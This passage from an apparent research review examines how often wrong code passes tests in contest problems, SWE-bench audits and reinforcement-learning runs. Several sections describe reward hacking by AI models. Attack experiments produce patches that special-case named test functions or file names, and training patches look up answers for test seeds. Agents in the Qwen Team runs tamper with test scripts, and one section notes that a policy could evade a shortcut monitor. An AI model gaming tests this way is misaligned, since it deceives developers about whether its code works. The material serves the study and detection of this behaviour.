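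Attacking programs this way takes a good deal of reasoning. DeepSeek V3.2 broke 65% of the programs it attacked, but only 24% with its reasoning mode switched off. Shi and colleagues then removed illegal inputs from several sets of tests and compared the sets on 1,000 problems that each have a single right answer.

| Tests | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 99.0% | 23.7% |
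| HardTests | 98.3% | 20.8% |
| TACO | 96.5% | 16.3% |
| CodeContests+ | 96.0% | 14.3% |
| CodeContests+ with CodeHacker's tests | 95.9% | 3.7% |

The last figure is probably too favourable, since the comparison seems to include the submissions the agent attacked. The other rates also depend on which programs the researchers use. With a different pool of submissions, *CodeContests-O* (2026) found that the original CodeContests accepted 18.5% of wrong programs and an enlarged version of CodeContests+ accepted 10.7%.

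Recent models score only slightly lower under the stricter tests. DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 83.3% to 81.6%, so about 2% of its programs that passed the weaker tests were wrong. Qwen3-32B without reasoning fell from 51.0% to 47.5%, which puts its share at about 7%.

Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *EvolveCoder*, repeated the search over several rounds. They collected 64 programs per problem from eight models. In each round, they gave a language model the results of a few of these programs on the current tests, and it wrote new tests to make the best ones fail or to separate programs that had so far given identical results. After three rounds, the average number of tests rose from 11 to 35, and the share of single attempts that passed fell from 43.8% to 31.2%.

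Some of that fall may come from faulty tests, because the model wrote the expected answers and they were not checked against a reference solution. To limit this, the method drops any test that fewer than 10% of the programs pass. That rule can also remove a valid test that only a rare correct program would pass.

### Training on stronger tests

All four teams also used their tests for training. Three of them started from Qwen3-4B and compared weaker tests with stronger ones. The first two teams' scores are single-attempt success rates on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems. The third team's scores are averages of five benchmark scores.

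| Stronger tests | Weaker tests | Before training | Trained on weaker tests | Trained on stronger tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardTests | TACO | 38.5 | 37.0 | 39.4 |
| CodeHacker | CodeContests+ | 42.5 | 43.9 | 46.7 |
| EvolveCoder, round 3 | EvolveCoder, round 0 | 44.8 | 46.6 | 49.0 |

The stronger tests gave scores 2.4 to 2.8 points higher each time. Wang, Liu and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, and found gains of similar size. Replacing the original CodeContests tests with their own raised its LiveCodeBench score from 95.8% to 96.5% on easy problems, from 78.6% to 81.2% on medium ones and from 32.9% to 34.0% on hard ones.

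Each of these differences is small enough that chance may explain part of it. He and colleagues tested on only 105 problems, so their gap is fewer than three problems, and CodeHacker's gain is eight problems out of 287. In a separate experiment, He and colleagues fine-tuned the model on its own programs. It scored 36.0% after training on programs that had passed, 34.0% after training on those that had failed and 32.8% after training on a random mixture of the two. There is no obvious reason for the mixture to do worst, which suggests that differences of a point or two mean little here. All four comparisons of tests still favour the stronger tests, but each team was evaluating tests it had made itself.

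Differences other than fewer false positives could also explain the results. TACO's tests also rejected about a fifth of correct programs in He and colleagues' measurements, and almost no programs earned a reward on many of the original CodeContests problems. EvolveCoder's final round had 15% more problems than its first. CodeHacker gives the cleanest comparison because its tests and those of CodeContests+ accept nearly the same share of correct programs and differ mainly in how many wrong ones they accept.

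None of the weaker suites caused a collapse like those in the planted-error experiments. Two of the three Qwen3-4B runs on weaker tests improved the model, and the third lowered its score by 1.5 points. But He and colleagues took their models from the first 100 steps, which is too early to show whether weak tests lower the model's final performance or only delay it.

### Mistakes in the official tests

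Official contest tests also miss some mistakes, although most of these measurements treat the site's verdict as the truth. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined 20,375 programs that the Japanese contest site AtCoder had accepted on 106 problems. Coding agents saw only the problem statement and one correct solution, and wrote up to 50 tests per problem. One agent's tests exposed 589 wrong programs (2.9%), and five agents together exposed 906 (4.4%).

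To confirm each case, the researchers compared the program's answer with those of eight accepted solutions and checked that the input was legal. The official tests remained slightly better overall. When rerun on programs that AtCoder had rejected, the official tests caught 93.6% of the logic errors, while the agents' tests caught between 91.9% and 93.2%.

*AetherCode* (2025) reports that its tests, partly curated by experts, accept every correct solution and reject every incorrect one among the solutions collected for it. This is a high standard, but a new policy may make mistakes that do not appear in those solutions, and the tests may miss them.

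### Why repositories may differ

The AtCoder audit depended heavily on exact problem statements. The agents' tests broke another 1,094 accepted programs, but only with inputs that the statements ruled out, so Xie and colleagues dropped those cases. If they had not known which inputs were legal, they would have more than doubled their count of wrong programs. GitHub issues rarely specify which inputs are legal. The one behind the Django password task, for example, didn't mention non-text passwords.

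Even short exercises can leave it unclear which inputs are valid. Liu and colleagues had to write explicit input rules for 83 of HumanEval's 164 exercises. They also found mistakes in 18 of the reference solutions, including one that rejected 31 December as a date. Researchers can catch such mistakes in contest problems by comparing many independent solutions, but a repository task usually has only the gold patch.

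Tests are also harder to write for software projects than for contest problems. A contest program reads and prints text, so a generator can quickly produce thousands of inputs. A change to a web framework may depend on files, databases or other parts of the project, which a useful test has to set up first. The mistakes are likely to differ too, since many contest programs fail because they are too slow, while most issues concern correct behaviour and set no time limit. Shi and colleagues suggest that their approach could extend to SWE-bench, but they tested it only on contest problems.

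## How often wrong patches pass in real repositories

Unlike submissions to contest sites, the patches that models write for GitHub issues don't come labeled right or wrong, so researchers have to decide what counts as wrong. Their estimates of the share of passing patches that are wrong range from under 1% to more than 40%, and differing definitions explain much of that range.

Some studies examine patches that models submitted while trying to solve a task. Others have a model attack the tests on purpose, which shows whether wrong patches can pass but not what models usually do.

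### Reading patches beside the gold patch

The simplest method is to read each passing patch and compare it with the gold patch. Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-Bench+*, did this for 251 patches with which SWE-Agent, an early coding agent running GPT-4, had passed SWE-bench's tests. Three researchers read the patches independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They attributed 78 of the passes (31%) to weak tests:

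- 32 patches were incorrect.
- 37 were incomplete, for instance because they left out an edge case that the gold patch handles.
- 9 changed different files or functions from the gold patch.

In another 82 cases, the issue or its comments already contained the solution. That is a serious flaw in a benchmark, but a patch copied from the issue can still be correct. On SWE-bench Verified, 25 of the agent's 112 passing patches (22%) were incorrect or incomplete.

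Reviewers can misjudge a patch if they read the code without running it. One of the "incorrect" patches, which adds a way to go through a Django ordered set backwards, may well do the same thing as the gold patch. Aleithan and colleagues distinguish the two because the gold patch reverses the whole underlying dictionary and the agent's patch reverses only its keys, but Python reverses a dictionary by returning its keys in reverse order. The "incorrect" label is also doubtful for the nine patches in different files, since developers can often fix a bug in more than one place.

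### Running two patches side by side

Wang and colleagues, who found the SymPy patch described in the first section, studied 877 passing patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified. They began by running every test file in each repository, which SWE-bench does not do. This exposed 68 wrong patches (7.8%). In one Django task, an agent had rewritten the code that encodes session data in an older format in a way that was incompatible with the existing decoder. The project had a test for this, but the benchmark didn't run it.

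To find differences that the developers' tests miss, the researchers built a tool called PatchDiff. It works as follows:

1. PatchDiff skips any patch whose code is identical to the gold patch, ignoring comments.
2. It runs the repository's tests with each patch and records which functions call which. It then picks up to ten functions that the tests call directly and that lead to the changed code by the shortest routes.
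3. For each function, GPT-4o-mini reads both patches and the surrounding code. It writes ten test files meant to pass with one patch and fail with the other.
4. If a file doesn't separate the patches and some of its tests fail with both, the model gets two rounds to repair it.
5. PatchDiff runs each successful test 20 times per patch. It keeps the test only if it passes every time with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

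PatchDiff found a difference in 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). On 133 of those patches, two existing test generators found no differences, while PatchDiff found differences in 56.

The researchers examined 77 of the 260 patches by hand to find out which differences were faults. They judged 22 (28.6%) certainly wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51 (66.2%). Half of the 22 wrong patches solved the reported problem but broke something else, and six fixed only part of the problem.

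A patch for Matplotlib, a plotting library, shows why so many cases stayed undecided. Saving a figure raised an error because its canvas attribute couldn't be saved. The agent's patch leaves the canvas out and sets it to "None" when the figure is loaded, which is common practice. With the gold patch, the canvas remains available after loading. It is unclear from the issue which behaviour the developers wanted, so more testing would not settle whether the agent's patch is wrong.

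If the sample of 77 patches is typical, about 74 of the 260 are wrong. Another 23 patches failed the full developer test suite, although PatchDiff detected no difference. Together, the two groups make up about 11% of all passing patches and raised the agents' scores by about six percentage points. Sampling error alone puts that share between roughly 8% and 14%. If every undecided patch were wrong, the share would be about 31%.

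### What maintainers would merge

A project's maintainers, the developers who decide which changes to accept, apply a broader standard. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study in which four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these patches, 265 had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. METR did not tell the maintainers which patches came from AI, and asked them to accept each one or request changes as they normally would.

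The maintainers also reviewed 47 gold patches that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's maintainer score by 0.68, so a score of 34%, for example, becomes 50%. On average, the models' maintainer scores were 34.9 points below their test scores before this correction and 24.2 points below after it. METR concludes that, even with the correction, maintainers would reject about half of the passing patches.

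The correction assumes that maintainers reject AI patches for incidental reasons as often as they reject gold patches. That may not hold, since the gold patches were already part of the projects and maintainers might have recognised some of them. METR also tried a looser standard, counting any patch that maintainers rated more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of gold patches met it, but the models' scores were still only about half their test scores. Strictness over final details therefore doesn't explain the whole gap.

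For each rejection, the maintainers chose a main reason:

- The patch didn't resolve the issue or contained bugs.
- It broke other code.
- Its code quality was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

METR's figure of about half includes patches that work but have poor style, which are not false positives in the sense used here. It therefore measures the gap between passing tests and producing mergeable code, not how often wrong code passes. The reasons for rejection also varied between models. Claude Opus 4 had hardly more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but on many tasks where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests, Claude Opus 4's patches fell short only on quality.

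The maintainers couldn't run tests or other automatic checks, so they may have missed some faults. Each model had only one attempt, without the feedback a human contributor would get. METR does not claim that the models could not write acceptable patches.

### What tests permit under attack

Rajan measured how many tasks had tests that a model could pass with a deliberately wrong patch. The 49 tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, all from Django or the astronomy library astropy. The model was given the issue and the fail-to-pass tests, along with an excerpt from the gold patch (its first 30 lines). It then proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the issue.

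Rajan counted a task as hackable only if a patch passed the tests but behaved differently from the gold patch. To check this, a second model wrote a script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and Rajan ran it with both patches. In their audit of the SWE-Gym training collection, Zhang and colleagues similarly counted a suspected error only if running code reproduced it.

| Attacking model | Tasks with any difference from the gold patch | Tasks with a difference on an input in the issue |
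|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, average of three runs | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without the gold excerpt, average of three runs | 32.0% | 10.2% |

Some of the successful patches simply special-case the tests. One astropy patch applies its fix only when one of two named test functions is running. A Django patch sets the security options for a database connection only if the file names match those in the test. But the middle column counts any difference, even on inputs the issue doesn't cover, so some of the patches it includes may be valid alternatives. When Rajan read Sonnet 4's patches and counted only clear hacks, the model's rate fell from 22.4% to 16.3%.

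The audit would have mistaken correct patches for exploits if it had not compared them with the gold patch. Three of the 14 tasks that Sonnet 4 appeared to have hacked had passed only with the gold patch. When Sonnet 5.5 did not see the gold excerpt, 28 of its 91 passing "exploits" matched the gold patch. Sonnet 5.5 may have remembered those fixes, or the shortest passing patch may be the correct one when a fix is small.

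These rates do not carry over directly to training, where nobody tells the policy to avoid solving the issue and it normally can't see the tests. Even the 32.0% rate comes from an attacker that could read the fail-to-pass tests.

Rajan also used the results of 134 public submissions to check whether ordinary agents benefit from hackable tasks. The submissions' pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on the 28 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 hacked in its first run than on other tasks of the same difficulty. But Sonnet 5.5 had produced a passing patch, right or wrong, on only 32 tasks, including those 28, and the gap for all 32 was almost as large, at 27.1 points. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from how easy the tasks are to pass. With three attack runs combined, the submissions still passed hackable tasks somewhat more often than the other tasks passed in those runs (p = 0.014),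 which suggests that the weak tests themselves have a modest effect.

### Wrong patches in training data

The most direct evidence about false rewards comes from patches that researchers have already used for training. SWE-smith released records of the 5,016 successful attempts used to fine-tune its agent, SWE-agent-LM-32B. The agent learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, but it still learned only from attempts that passed the tests.

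Rajan extracted the patches from 3,973 of the records and set aside the 280 that matched the gold fix. From the rest, the audit took one patch per task in 12 repositories and compared 873 of them with the gold fix by running code. The results depend heavily on how much of a difference counts:

| Result of the comparison | Patches | Share of 873 |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves differently on at least one input | 530 | 60.7% |
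| Behaves differently on a case the issue describes | 169 | 19.4% |
| Judged by a model to be a wrong fix | 60 | 6.9% |

Most of the 169 differences were harmless, such as a change in ordering or formatting. One wrong fix stops a login service from checking for a secure connection, and another leaves a registry loading only 400 of its 589 components. Some patches also special-case the tests. One skips the exact path the test checks, and another recognises the random seeds used in the tests and looks up the answers in a table.

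A second model reviewed the 169 patches without seeing the first model's verdicts. It agreed that 56 of the 60 patches the first model had judged wrong were wrong, and it judged 32 others wrong. The share of wrong patches is therefore 6.4% if both models must agree and 10.5% if either verdict is enough. No person labelled any of the cases.

Rajan's choice of patches raises the 6.9% in one way and lowers it in another. Including patches that match the gold fix would lower the figure by about half a point. But the models reviewed only patches that differed on a case in the issue, which leaves out 361 that differed elsewhere. Half of the certainly wrong patches in the PatchDiff study had broken something unrelated to the issue, and this review would probably miss many such faults.

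Rajan applied the same procedure to R2E-Gym, another public collection used to train an agent. Of 485 patches, 81 (16.7%) differed from the gold patch on a case in the issue, and 26 (5.4%) were wrong. One of the wrong patches sends a cookie to every subdomain of a website, although the setting is meant to prevent this.

The rate was lower in Open-SWE-Traces, a collection from NVIDIA. Rajan sampled 400 rewarded attempts from 229 repositories, obtained a clear comparison for 384 and confirmed that 9 of these (2.3%) were wrong fixes. This sample is broader, but the review was also stricter, because two models had to flag a patch as wrong before a third made the final decision. Eight patches flagged by only one of the two got no further review. Counting all eight as wrong would raise the rate to 4.4%.

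In two of the nine cases, the tests checked only unrelated work that the developers had included in the same pull request. A patch could earn the reward without addressing the issue at all.

### One violated requirement among many

Another way to judge a patch is to check it against every requirement in the task description, as the automatic auditor in *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does. GPT-5.5 first splits the description into separate requirements. It then looks through the patch for code that the tests never run, special-casing and other possible faults, and writes a test for each problem it suspects. Each test must fail on the agent's patch and pass on the gold patch. A reviewing model then checks that the task description requires the tested behaviour. One valid failing test is enough to reject the patch.

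Official tests can miss large faults. One task from Navidrome, a music server, required the server to store the paths of each album's image files in a new database column. The official test checks only that a folder scan finds the file `cover.jpg`. GPT-5.6 wrote the scanning code but never created the column, so the server had nowhere to store the paths. The patch passed the official test, although the repository's other tests failed with an error about the missing column.

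The audit covered 4,487 passing attempts on five benchmarks and rejected 34.4% of them. The table gives the counts for the three largest benchmarks. DeepSWE consists of 113 new tasks with hand-written tests, which its developers designed to avoid the weaknesses of tests taken from pull requests. The last column is calculated from the audit's counts, on the assumption that every patch the official tests rejected was wrong.

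| Benchmark | Attempts | Passed | Passed but rejected by the audit | Wrong share of passes | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1,000 | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 24% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 1,462 | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 24% |
| DeepSWE | 6,236 | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 27% |

The tests on all three benchmarks have similar false-positive rates, accepting about a quarter of wrong patches, but the share of passing patches that are wrong is almost six times as high on DeepSWE as on SWE-bench Verified. This gap comes mainly from the models' success rates, as in the first section's arithmetic. If the patches that the audit rejected are counted as wrong, 74% of attempts on SWE-bench Verified were correct, compared with 26% on DeepSWE.

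The true false-positive rates may be higher, because some patches that the official tests rejected were probably correct. Success on SWE-bench Verified may also reflect memorization, since a model that has memorized the merged fix is less likely to submit a wrong one. OpenAI found that contamination, meaning that models had seen the tasks or their solutions in training, was one reason the benchmark no longer gave a meaningful signal.

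### Why two audits of DeepSWE disagree

Rajan also examined DeepSWE, using a slightly later version and the passing patches of five leading models. Only 0.9% of these patches were confirmed to be wrong fixes, whereas Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5%. The two audits found differences at almost the same rate, and their results diverged only after Rajan's reviewers judged which differences mattered.

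| Stage of Rajan's audit | Patches | Share of passes |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the official tests | 1,344 | 100% |
| Differed from the gold patch on a stated requirement | 542 | 40% |
| Called wrong by both of two models | 47 | 3.5% |
| Confirmed wrong by a final, stricter review | 12 | 0.9% |

TestJack's reviewer decides whether the description requires the tested behaviour. If it does, any patch that fails the test is rejected, however minor the fault. Rajan's reviewers assess the patch itself and can dismiss a difference as harmless. They must also agree to reject a patch, so a single doubtful verdict prevents rejection. Of the 47 patches that reached the final review, 20 were harmless and 15 remained uncertain.

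Long task descriptions make TestJack's standard very hard to meet. Its instructions to the auditing model suggest that a task typically has 15 to 60 separate requirements. If a task has 30 and a patch has an independent 2% chance of missing each one, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%, even though the average patch meets 98% of the requirements.

One DeepSWE task is to write a store that manages web cookies, and the description says to send "secure" cookies only over HTTPS. A patch by Claude Opus 4.8 also sends them over `wss`, another kind of encrypted connection. TestJack counts this as a violation, which is correct on a literal reading of the description. A reviewer judging whether the patch as a whole is a wrong fix might well accept it.

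Some descriptions are also ambiguous. One task for Textual, a library for text-based interfaces, introduces a flag for whether a log display is "following the end", but the description doesn't define the flag's value when automatic scrolling is off. In that case, all 30 patches that TestJack examined set the flag to true, while the gold patch sets it to false. Yao and colleagues classify a description as unclear if it leaves a requirement unstated and most models miss that requirement, which is the case for 29 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks. This rule can also misclassify real faults in patches as unclear descriptions, since models may skip a requirement because it seems unlikely to be tested.

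Whether a patch is rejected also depends on the method. A reduced version of TestJack audits only a few patches per task and runs the resulting tests on all the others. It rejected 64.0% of the same 2,848 passing patches, but the full audit had accepted about half of those rejected patches. SWE-ABS, which writes its tests without seeing any agent's patch, rejected only 8.6% of the 2,848.

Rajan describes the 0.9% as a lower bound, and the true rate is probably much higher. The new tests written for the 12 confirmed patches were run on every passing patch for the same eight tasks and rejected another 19 that nobody had reviewed. TestJack's 43.5% better fits the definition of a false positive, because a patch that violates a stated requirement is wrong even if the fault is small. But it depends on one model's reading of each requirement, and it counts a missing database column the same as an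 extra type of encrypted connection. Human review of a random sample of the disputed patches would narrow the range considerably.

### Comparing the estimates

Studies that looked for faults in the behaviour of patches that passed SWE-bench Verified estimate that roughly 8% to 22% of those patches are wrong. SWE-ABS puts the share at about 20%. The studies cover different agents, so the range reflects differences in the patches as well as in the methods.

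The attack rates count tasks, not patches, and they are not an upper limit on how often wrong patches pass in normal use. Rajan's attacks on DeepSWE succeeded on 9 of 112 tasks. The 12 confirmed wrong patches came from eight other tasks, where models trying to solve the problem made mistakes that the attacks had not exposed.

In the table, the rates are shares of passing patches except in the last two rows, which give shares of tasks.

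| Study | Population | What counts as wrong | Who or what decided | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleithan and colleagues | 251 passes by one agent, SWE-bench | Incorrect, incomplete or in a different place from the gold patch | Researchers, by reading | 31% |
| Wang and colleagues | 877 passes by three agents, SWE-bench Verified | Fails any of the developers' functional tests | Running the tests | 7.8% |
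| Wang and colleagues | The same 877 | Behaves differently from the gold patch | Generated tests | 29.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | The same 877, estimated from a sample | Certainly incorrect | Researchers, with test results | About 11% |
| METR | 265 passes by five models, SWE-bench Verified | Not mergeable, including for poor quality | Maintainers | About half, after correction |
| Yao and colleagues | 805 passes by GPT-5.6, SWE-bench Verified | Violates at least one requirement | Models, with a failing test | 7.6% |
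| Yao and colleagues | 2,848 passes, DeepSWE | Violates at least one requirement | Models, with a failing test | 43.5% |
| Rajan | 1,344 passes by five models, DeepSWE | Wrong fix | Three model reviews, after running code | 0.9% |
| Rajan | 873 training patches, SWE-smith | Wrong fix | One model review, after running code | 6.9% |
| Rajan | 485 training patches, R2E-Gym | Wrong fix | One model review, after running code | 5.4% |
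| Rajan | 384 training patches, Open-SWE-Traces | Wrong fix | Three model reviews, after running code | 2.3% |
| Rajan | 49 tasks attacked by Claude Sonnet 4 | Accepts a patch that behaves differently from the gold patch | Running code | 22.4% of tasks |
| Rajan | The same 49 attacked by Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Accepts a patch that behaves differently from the gold patch | Running code | 57.8% of tasks |

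## Whether training increases the share of wrong code that passes

The error rates in the last two sections describe code that models had already written. Training changes what a model writes, so a test suite that works tolerably well at the start may accept much more wrong code by the end. False rewards increased in this way in the arithmetic task with planted errors, where one habit could earn a false reward on every question. The gaps in real test suites are unintentional, and the evidence from training on real tasks is mixed.

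A policy can move towards those gaps in two ways. The first is selection of existing errors. Suppose an exercise asks for the largest number in a list, and no test uses a list of only negative numbers. An incorrect program that starts its search from zero will pass. If the policy already wrote such programs before training, the reward reinforces them along with the correct ones. The second is learned exploitation, in which the policy learns a new behavior, such as leaving out cases that tests tend to omit.

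Reinforcing wrong answers that a model already gives can do at least as much harm as teaching it new ones. The "python" answers that ruined Egashira and colleagues' models existed before training, and the reward made them more common until the models produced little else. To tell whether weak tests are doing harm, researchers need to know both where the errors come from and whether they become more common during training.

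### The same exercises with weak and strong tests

In an audit of SWE-bench Verified and R2E-Gym, Rajan had called for an experiment directly comparing training on tasks with weak tests to training on the same tasks with repaired tests. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, did this with MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. (This is a different Zhang from the lead author of *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*) Zhang preregistered the main comparisons, including the analysis and the criteria for judging it, before collecting the data.

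The experiment had two arms, which used the same starting model, exercises, random seeds and settings but different tests. Rewards in the weak arm were based on MBPP's original tests, about three per exercise. The strong arm replaced these with the extra tests from MBPP+, about 105 per exercise. Each arm had five runs, and each run trained on 250 exercises with GRPO for 400 updates. The trained models then attempted 292 held-out exercises, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval, and their answers were checked with the larger test suites.

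With Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, the strong arm finished 0.20 percentage points ahead on the held-out exercises (90% confidence interval −0.42 to +0.74). The one-sided 95% upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points, half the 1.5 points Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss. Two other small models, deepseek-coder-1.3b and Llama-3.2-1B, also stayed within that margin overall, although Llama's scores on the MBPP exercises alone varied too much to rule out a larger loss.

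The gap looks larger relative to the gains from training. Both arms of the Qwen experiment improved by 2.3 to 2.9 points on held-out MBPP exercises and by 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval, or about two points overall, so a loss of 0.75 points would be roughly a third of the gain. The experiment rules out a large loss in absolute terms, but training added so little that weak tests could not have taken much away.

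### What the false rewards paid for

About 15% of the rewarded programs in the weak arm passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. The five Qwen runs produced 2,821 of these apparent false positives. Zhang classified all of them using written rules for each exercise and confirmed that 1,342 (47.6%) were wrong. The uncertainty interval is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because the errors cluster in certain exercises. So about 7% of all rewarded programs were confirmed to be wrong.

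Most of the others failed because of the extra tests or the way they were run. Some of those tests rejected correct code, used inputs that the exercise did not allow, or accepted only one of several reasonable conventions. Other programs hit a time or memory limit. The confirmed share started at 68.8% under the first set of rules and fell with each revision as Zhang excused more programs. It was 45.4% for the DeepSeek model and 62.8% for Llama, whose programs were checked least thoroughly.

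These mistakes complicate the comparison between the arms. The strong arm sometimes got no reward for correct code, which would make strong tests look less useful than they are. But the held-out scores came from the same kind of tests that the strong arm trained on, which would favour that arm. The 0.20-point gap is therefore the difference between training on two imperfect suites, and it does not measure the full effect of false positives.

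A small check before training predicted which exercises would produce more false rewards. Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and, among those that passed the original tests, measured the fraction that failed the extra tests. Across exercises, this fraction had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewarded programs that were false positives during training. On the 77 exercises where the check had found at least one such program, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest. About half of the false positives came from 18 of the 250 test suites.

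The harm might also be concentrated in some exercises, and an average over all held-out exercises would then hide it. On the 47 held-out MBPP exercises with leaky original tests, the strong arm of the Qwen experiment finished 1.6 points ahead, compared with 0.03 points on the other 81. But five exercises accounted for 60% of that difference, and Zhang made this comparison only after seeing the data. With the DeepSeek model, the weak arm did better instead, by 1.4 points.

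### Existing errors or new ones

If the policies had been learning to exploit the tests, false positives should have made up a growing share of the rewarded programs. In the Qwen runs, the share was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The share was also flat for Llama and fell slightly for the DeepSeek model.

The largest recurring source of false positives yielded 55 confirmed wrong programs, all different, so the wrong programs did not converge on a single trick either. A search for signs of special-casing and similar cheating found none, and the programs looked like real attempts to solve the problems, but with bugs.

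Zhang then sampled new programs from the three untrained models and kept only those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. For 9 of 11 recurring errors, these programs gave the characteristic wrong output at least as often as the trained models' false positives did. Pooling the three models lowers the count to 7. The models came from different developers and made the same mistakes before any reinforcement learning.

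The way GRPO assigns rewards helps explain why the share stayed flat. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* analyses such changes with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In the equation's simplest form, selection changes the average of a trait in proportion to the trait's covariance with reproductive success, which here is reward. Wrong programs earn less reward on average, so they become rarer overall. Among programs that pass, however, correct and wrong ones earn the same reward, so the covariance is zero and selection does not change the share that is wrong.

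In 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive, so the update reinforced only wrong code. The problem was worst on exercises where all the passing programs in the check before training were false positives. On those exercises, only 14.9% of the groups with mixed rewards contained a correct solution, compared with 98.8% on exercises without a detected leak.

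The runs may have been too short for that pressure to have a visible effect. The published totals imply about 6,400 programs per run, or 800 groups of eight, so each exercise came up only about three times. That is hardly enough for one wrong program to replace the correct ones, and the same was true of Rad and colleagues' own experiment.

The models may also have been unable to recognise their own mistakes. Zhang tried to separate the trained models' false positives from their correct programs using the probabilities the models assigned to them, and got a score of 0.52 to 0.54, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.6 scored about 0.96 just by reading the same kind of code. The small models' behaviour is weak evidence of what a policy would learn if it could recognise which of its mistakes the tests were missing.

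The false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, can also change while the share of wrong passes stays flat. The following invented figures show how this can happen.

| Stage of training | Correct | Wrong but accepted | Wrong and rejected | Share of passes that are wrong | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 8% | 52% | 17% | 13% |
| Late | 50% | 10% | 40% | 17% | 20% |

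Training has removed many of the wrong programs that fail, so a larger share of the remaining wrong programs pass. This happens even when the policy learns nothing about the tests. The rewards are no less trustworthy than before, since 17% of the passing programs are wrong in both rows. But measuring the tests' strictness on the untrained model's mistakes would overestimate the share of later mistakes that the tests catch.

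### Twice as many updates

Four hundred updates is a short run, so Zhang preregistered a second experiment with 800. It used the DeepSeek and Llama models, with three new runs per arm for each, and measured the share of groups in which every passing program was a false positive. This share would count as growing only if it had a clear upward slope, was higher in the second half than in the first, and a related measure was consistent with growth. None of these conditions held for either model. Correct passes rose throughout, by about 0.8 points per 100 updates for the DeepSeek model and 1.3 for Llama, so the models were still learning.

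The DeepSeek result is stronger than the Llama result because its runs had an 80% chance of detecting a slope of 0.43 points per 100 updates, or about 3.4 points over the whole run. The Llama runs varied more and would probably not have detected a rise of four points. Both experiments also used the same 250 exercises as before, so even at this length each exercise came up only about six times.

Zhang limits the conclusion to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and short exercises, and notes that other researchers have found more reward hacking on longer tasks. A model that writes a single function has few ways to earn a reward other than writing code that passes. But an agent working in a repository can also read files, run commands and sometimes reach the internet.

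### Shortcuts that did spread

*The Verification Horizon* describes runs in which the Qwen Team trained a version of Qwen-Turbo as an agent on tasks built from GitHub pull requests. The team had already removed later changes from the repositories' histories and cut off network access for tasks that did not need it. In the run without further safeguards, the pass rate stayed high while the share of attempts that passed legitimately fell sharply late in training.

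In a second run, the team added a behaviour monitor that examined everything the agent did during an attempt, not just the final patch, and reduced the reward when it found a known kind of shortcut. The team calls a pass "clean" if it did not trigger the monitor. The table gives the percentage of attempts that passed on three versions of SWE-bench. The total is the sum of the clean passes and the others.

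| Benchmark | All passes, no monitor | Clean passes, no monitor | All passes, with monitor | Clean passes, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.8 | 36.5 | 65.7 | 65.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 74.5 | 50.7 | 67.2 | 66.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 54.0 | 33.4 | 50.4 | 50.3 |
| Average | 68.8 | 40.2 | 61.1 | 60.5 |

Training with the monitor cut passes won by shortcuts from 28.6% of attempts to 0.6% and raised clean passes by 20 points. The model trained without the monitor still had an overall pass rate almost eight points higher, so a developer who compared only pass rates would have picked the wrong model.

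Most of these shortcuts did not depend on gaps in what the tests covered. They included finding an existing fix, searching a repository's history for clues, and interfering with the tests or the scripts that run them. A fix that an agent looked up may be correct. It is still a failure of training, because the model practised searching instead of debugging, but a correct fix is not a false positive in the sense of a wrong patch that passes. A patch that passes without the monitor finding a shortcut may also still be wrong, because the monitor checks how the agent worked and only the tests check correctness.

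The team also used the same monitor to penalize shortcuts during training and to measure them afterwards. The policy could have learned shortcuts that the monitor misses, which would make the 0.6% too low. The team tried to prevent this by regularly reviewing new attempts, including ones that had passed without an alarm, and adding any new shortcuts to the monitor's list. The large rise in clean passes is hard to explain by evasion alone, but an independent check of the patches would show how much of it was real.

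### Whether shared shortcuts explain the difference

The two results would be consistent if a policy learns little it can reuse from gaps specific to one task's tests, whereas a shortcut such as looking up the fix can earn rewards on thousands of tasks.

However, the comparison is far from controlled. The Qwen Team's agent worked on longer tasks and had tools that Zhang's MBPP models lacked. Zhang's models had no fix to look up and no test script to alter, so those runs cannot show whether such shortcuts would have spread. The Qwen Team did not measure whether ordinary gaps in test coverage produced a growing share of wrong patches.

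Most MBPP exercises also leave unusual inputs untested, because they have only about three tests each. A policy could have learned a general habit of ignoring such inputs, yet false positives did not become a larger share of the passes. One likely reason is that a program that handles unusual inputs correctly passes just as often as one that ignores them. The reward therefore favours ignoring them only when code that handles them is harder for the model to get right.

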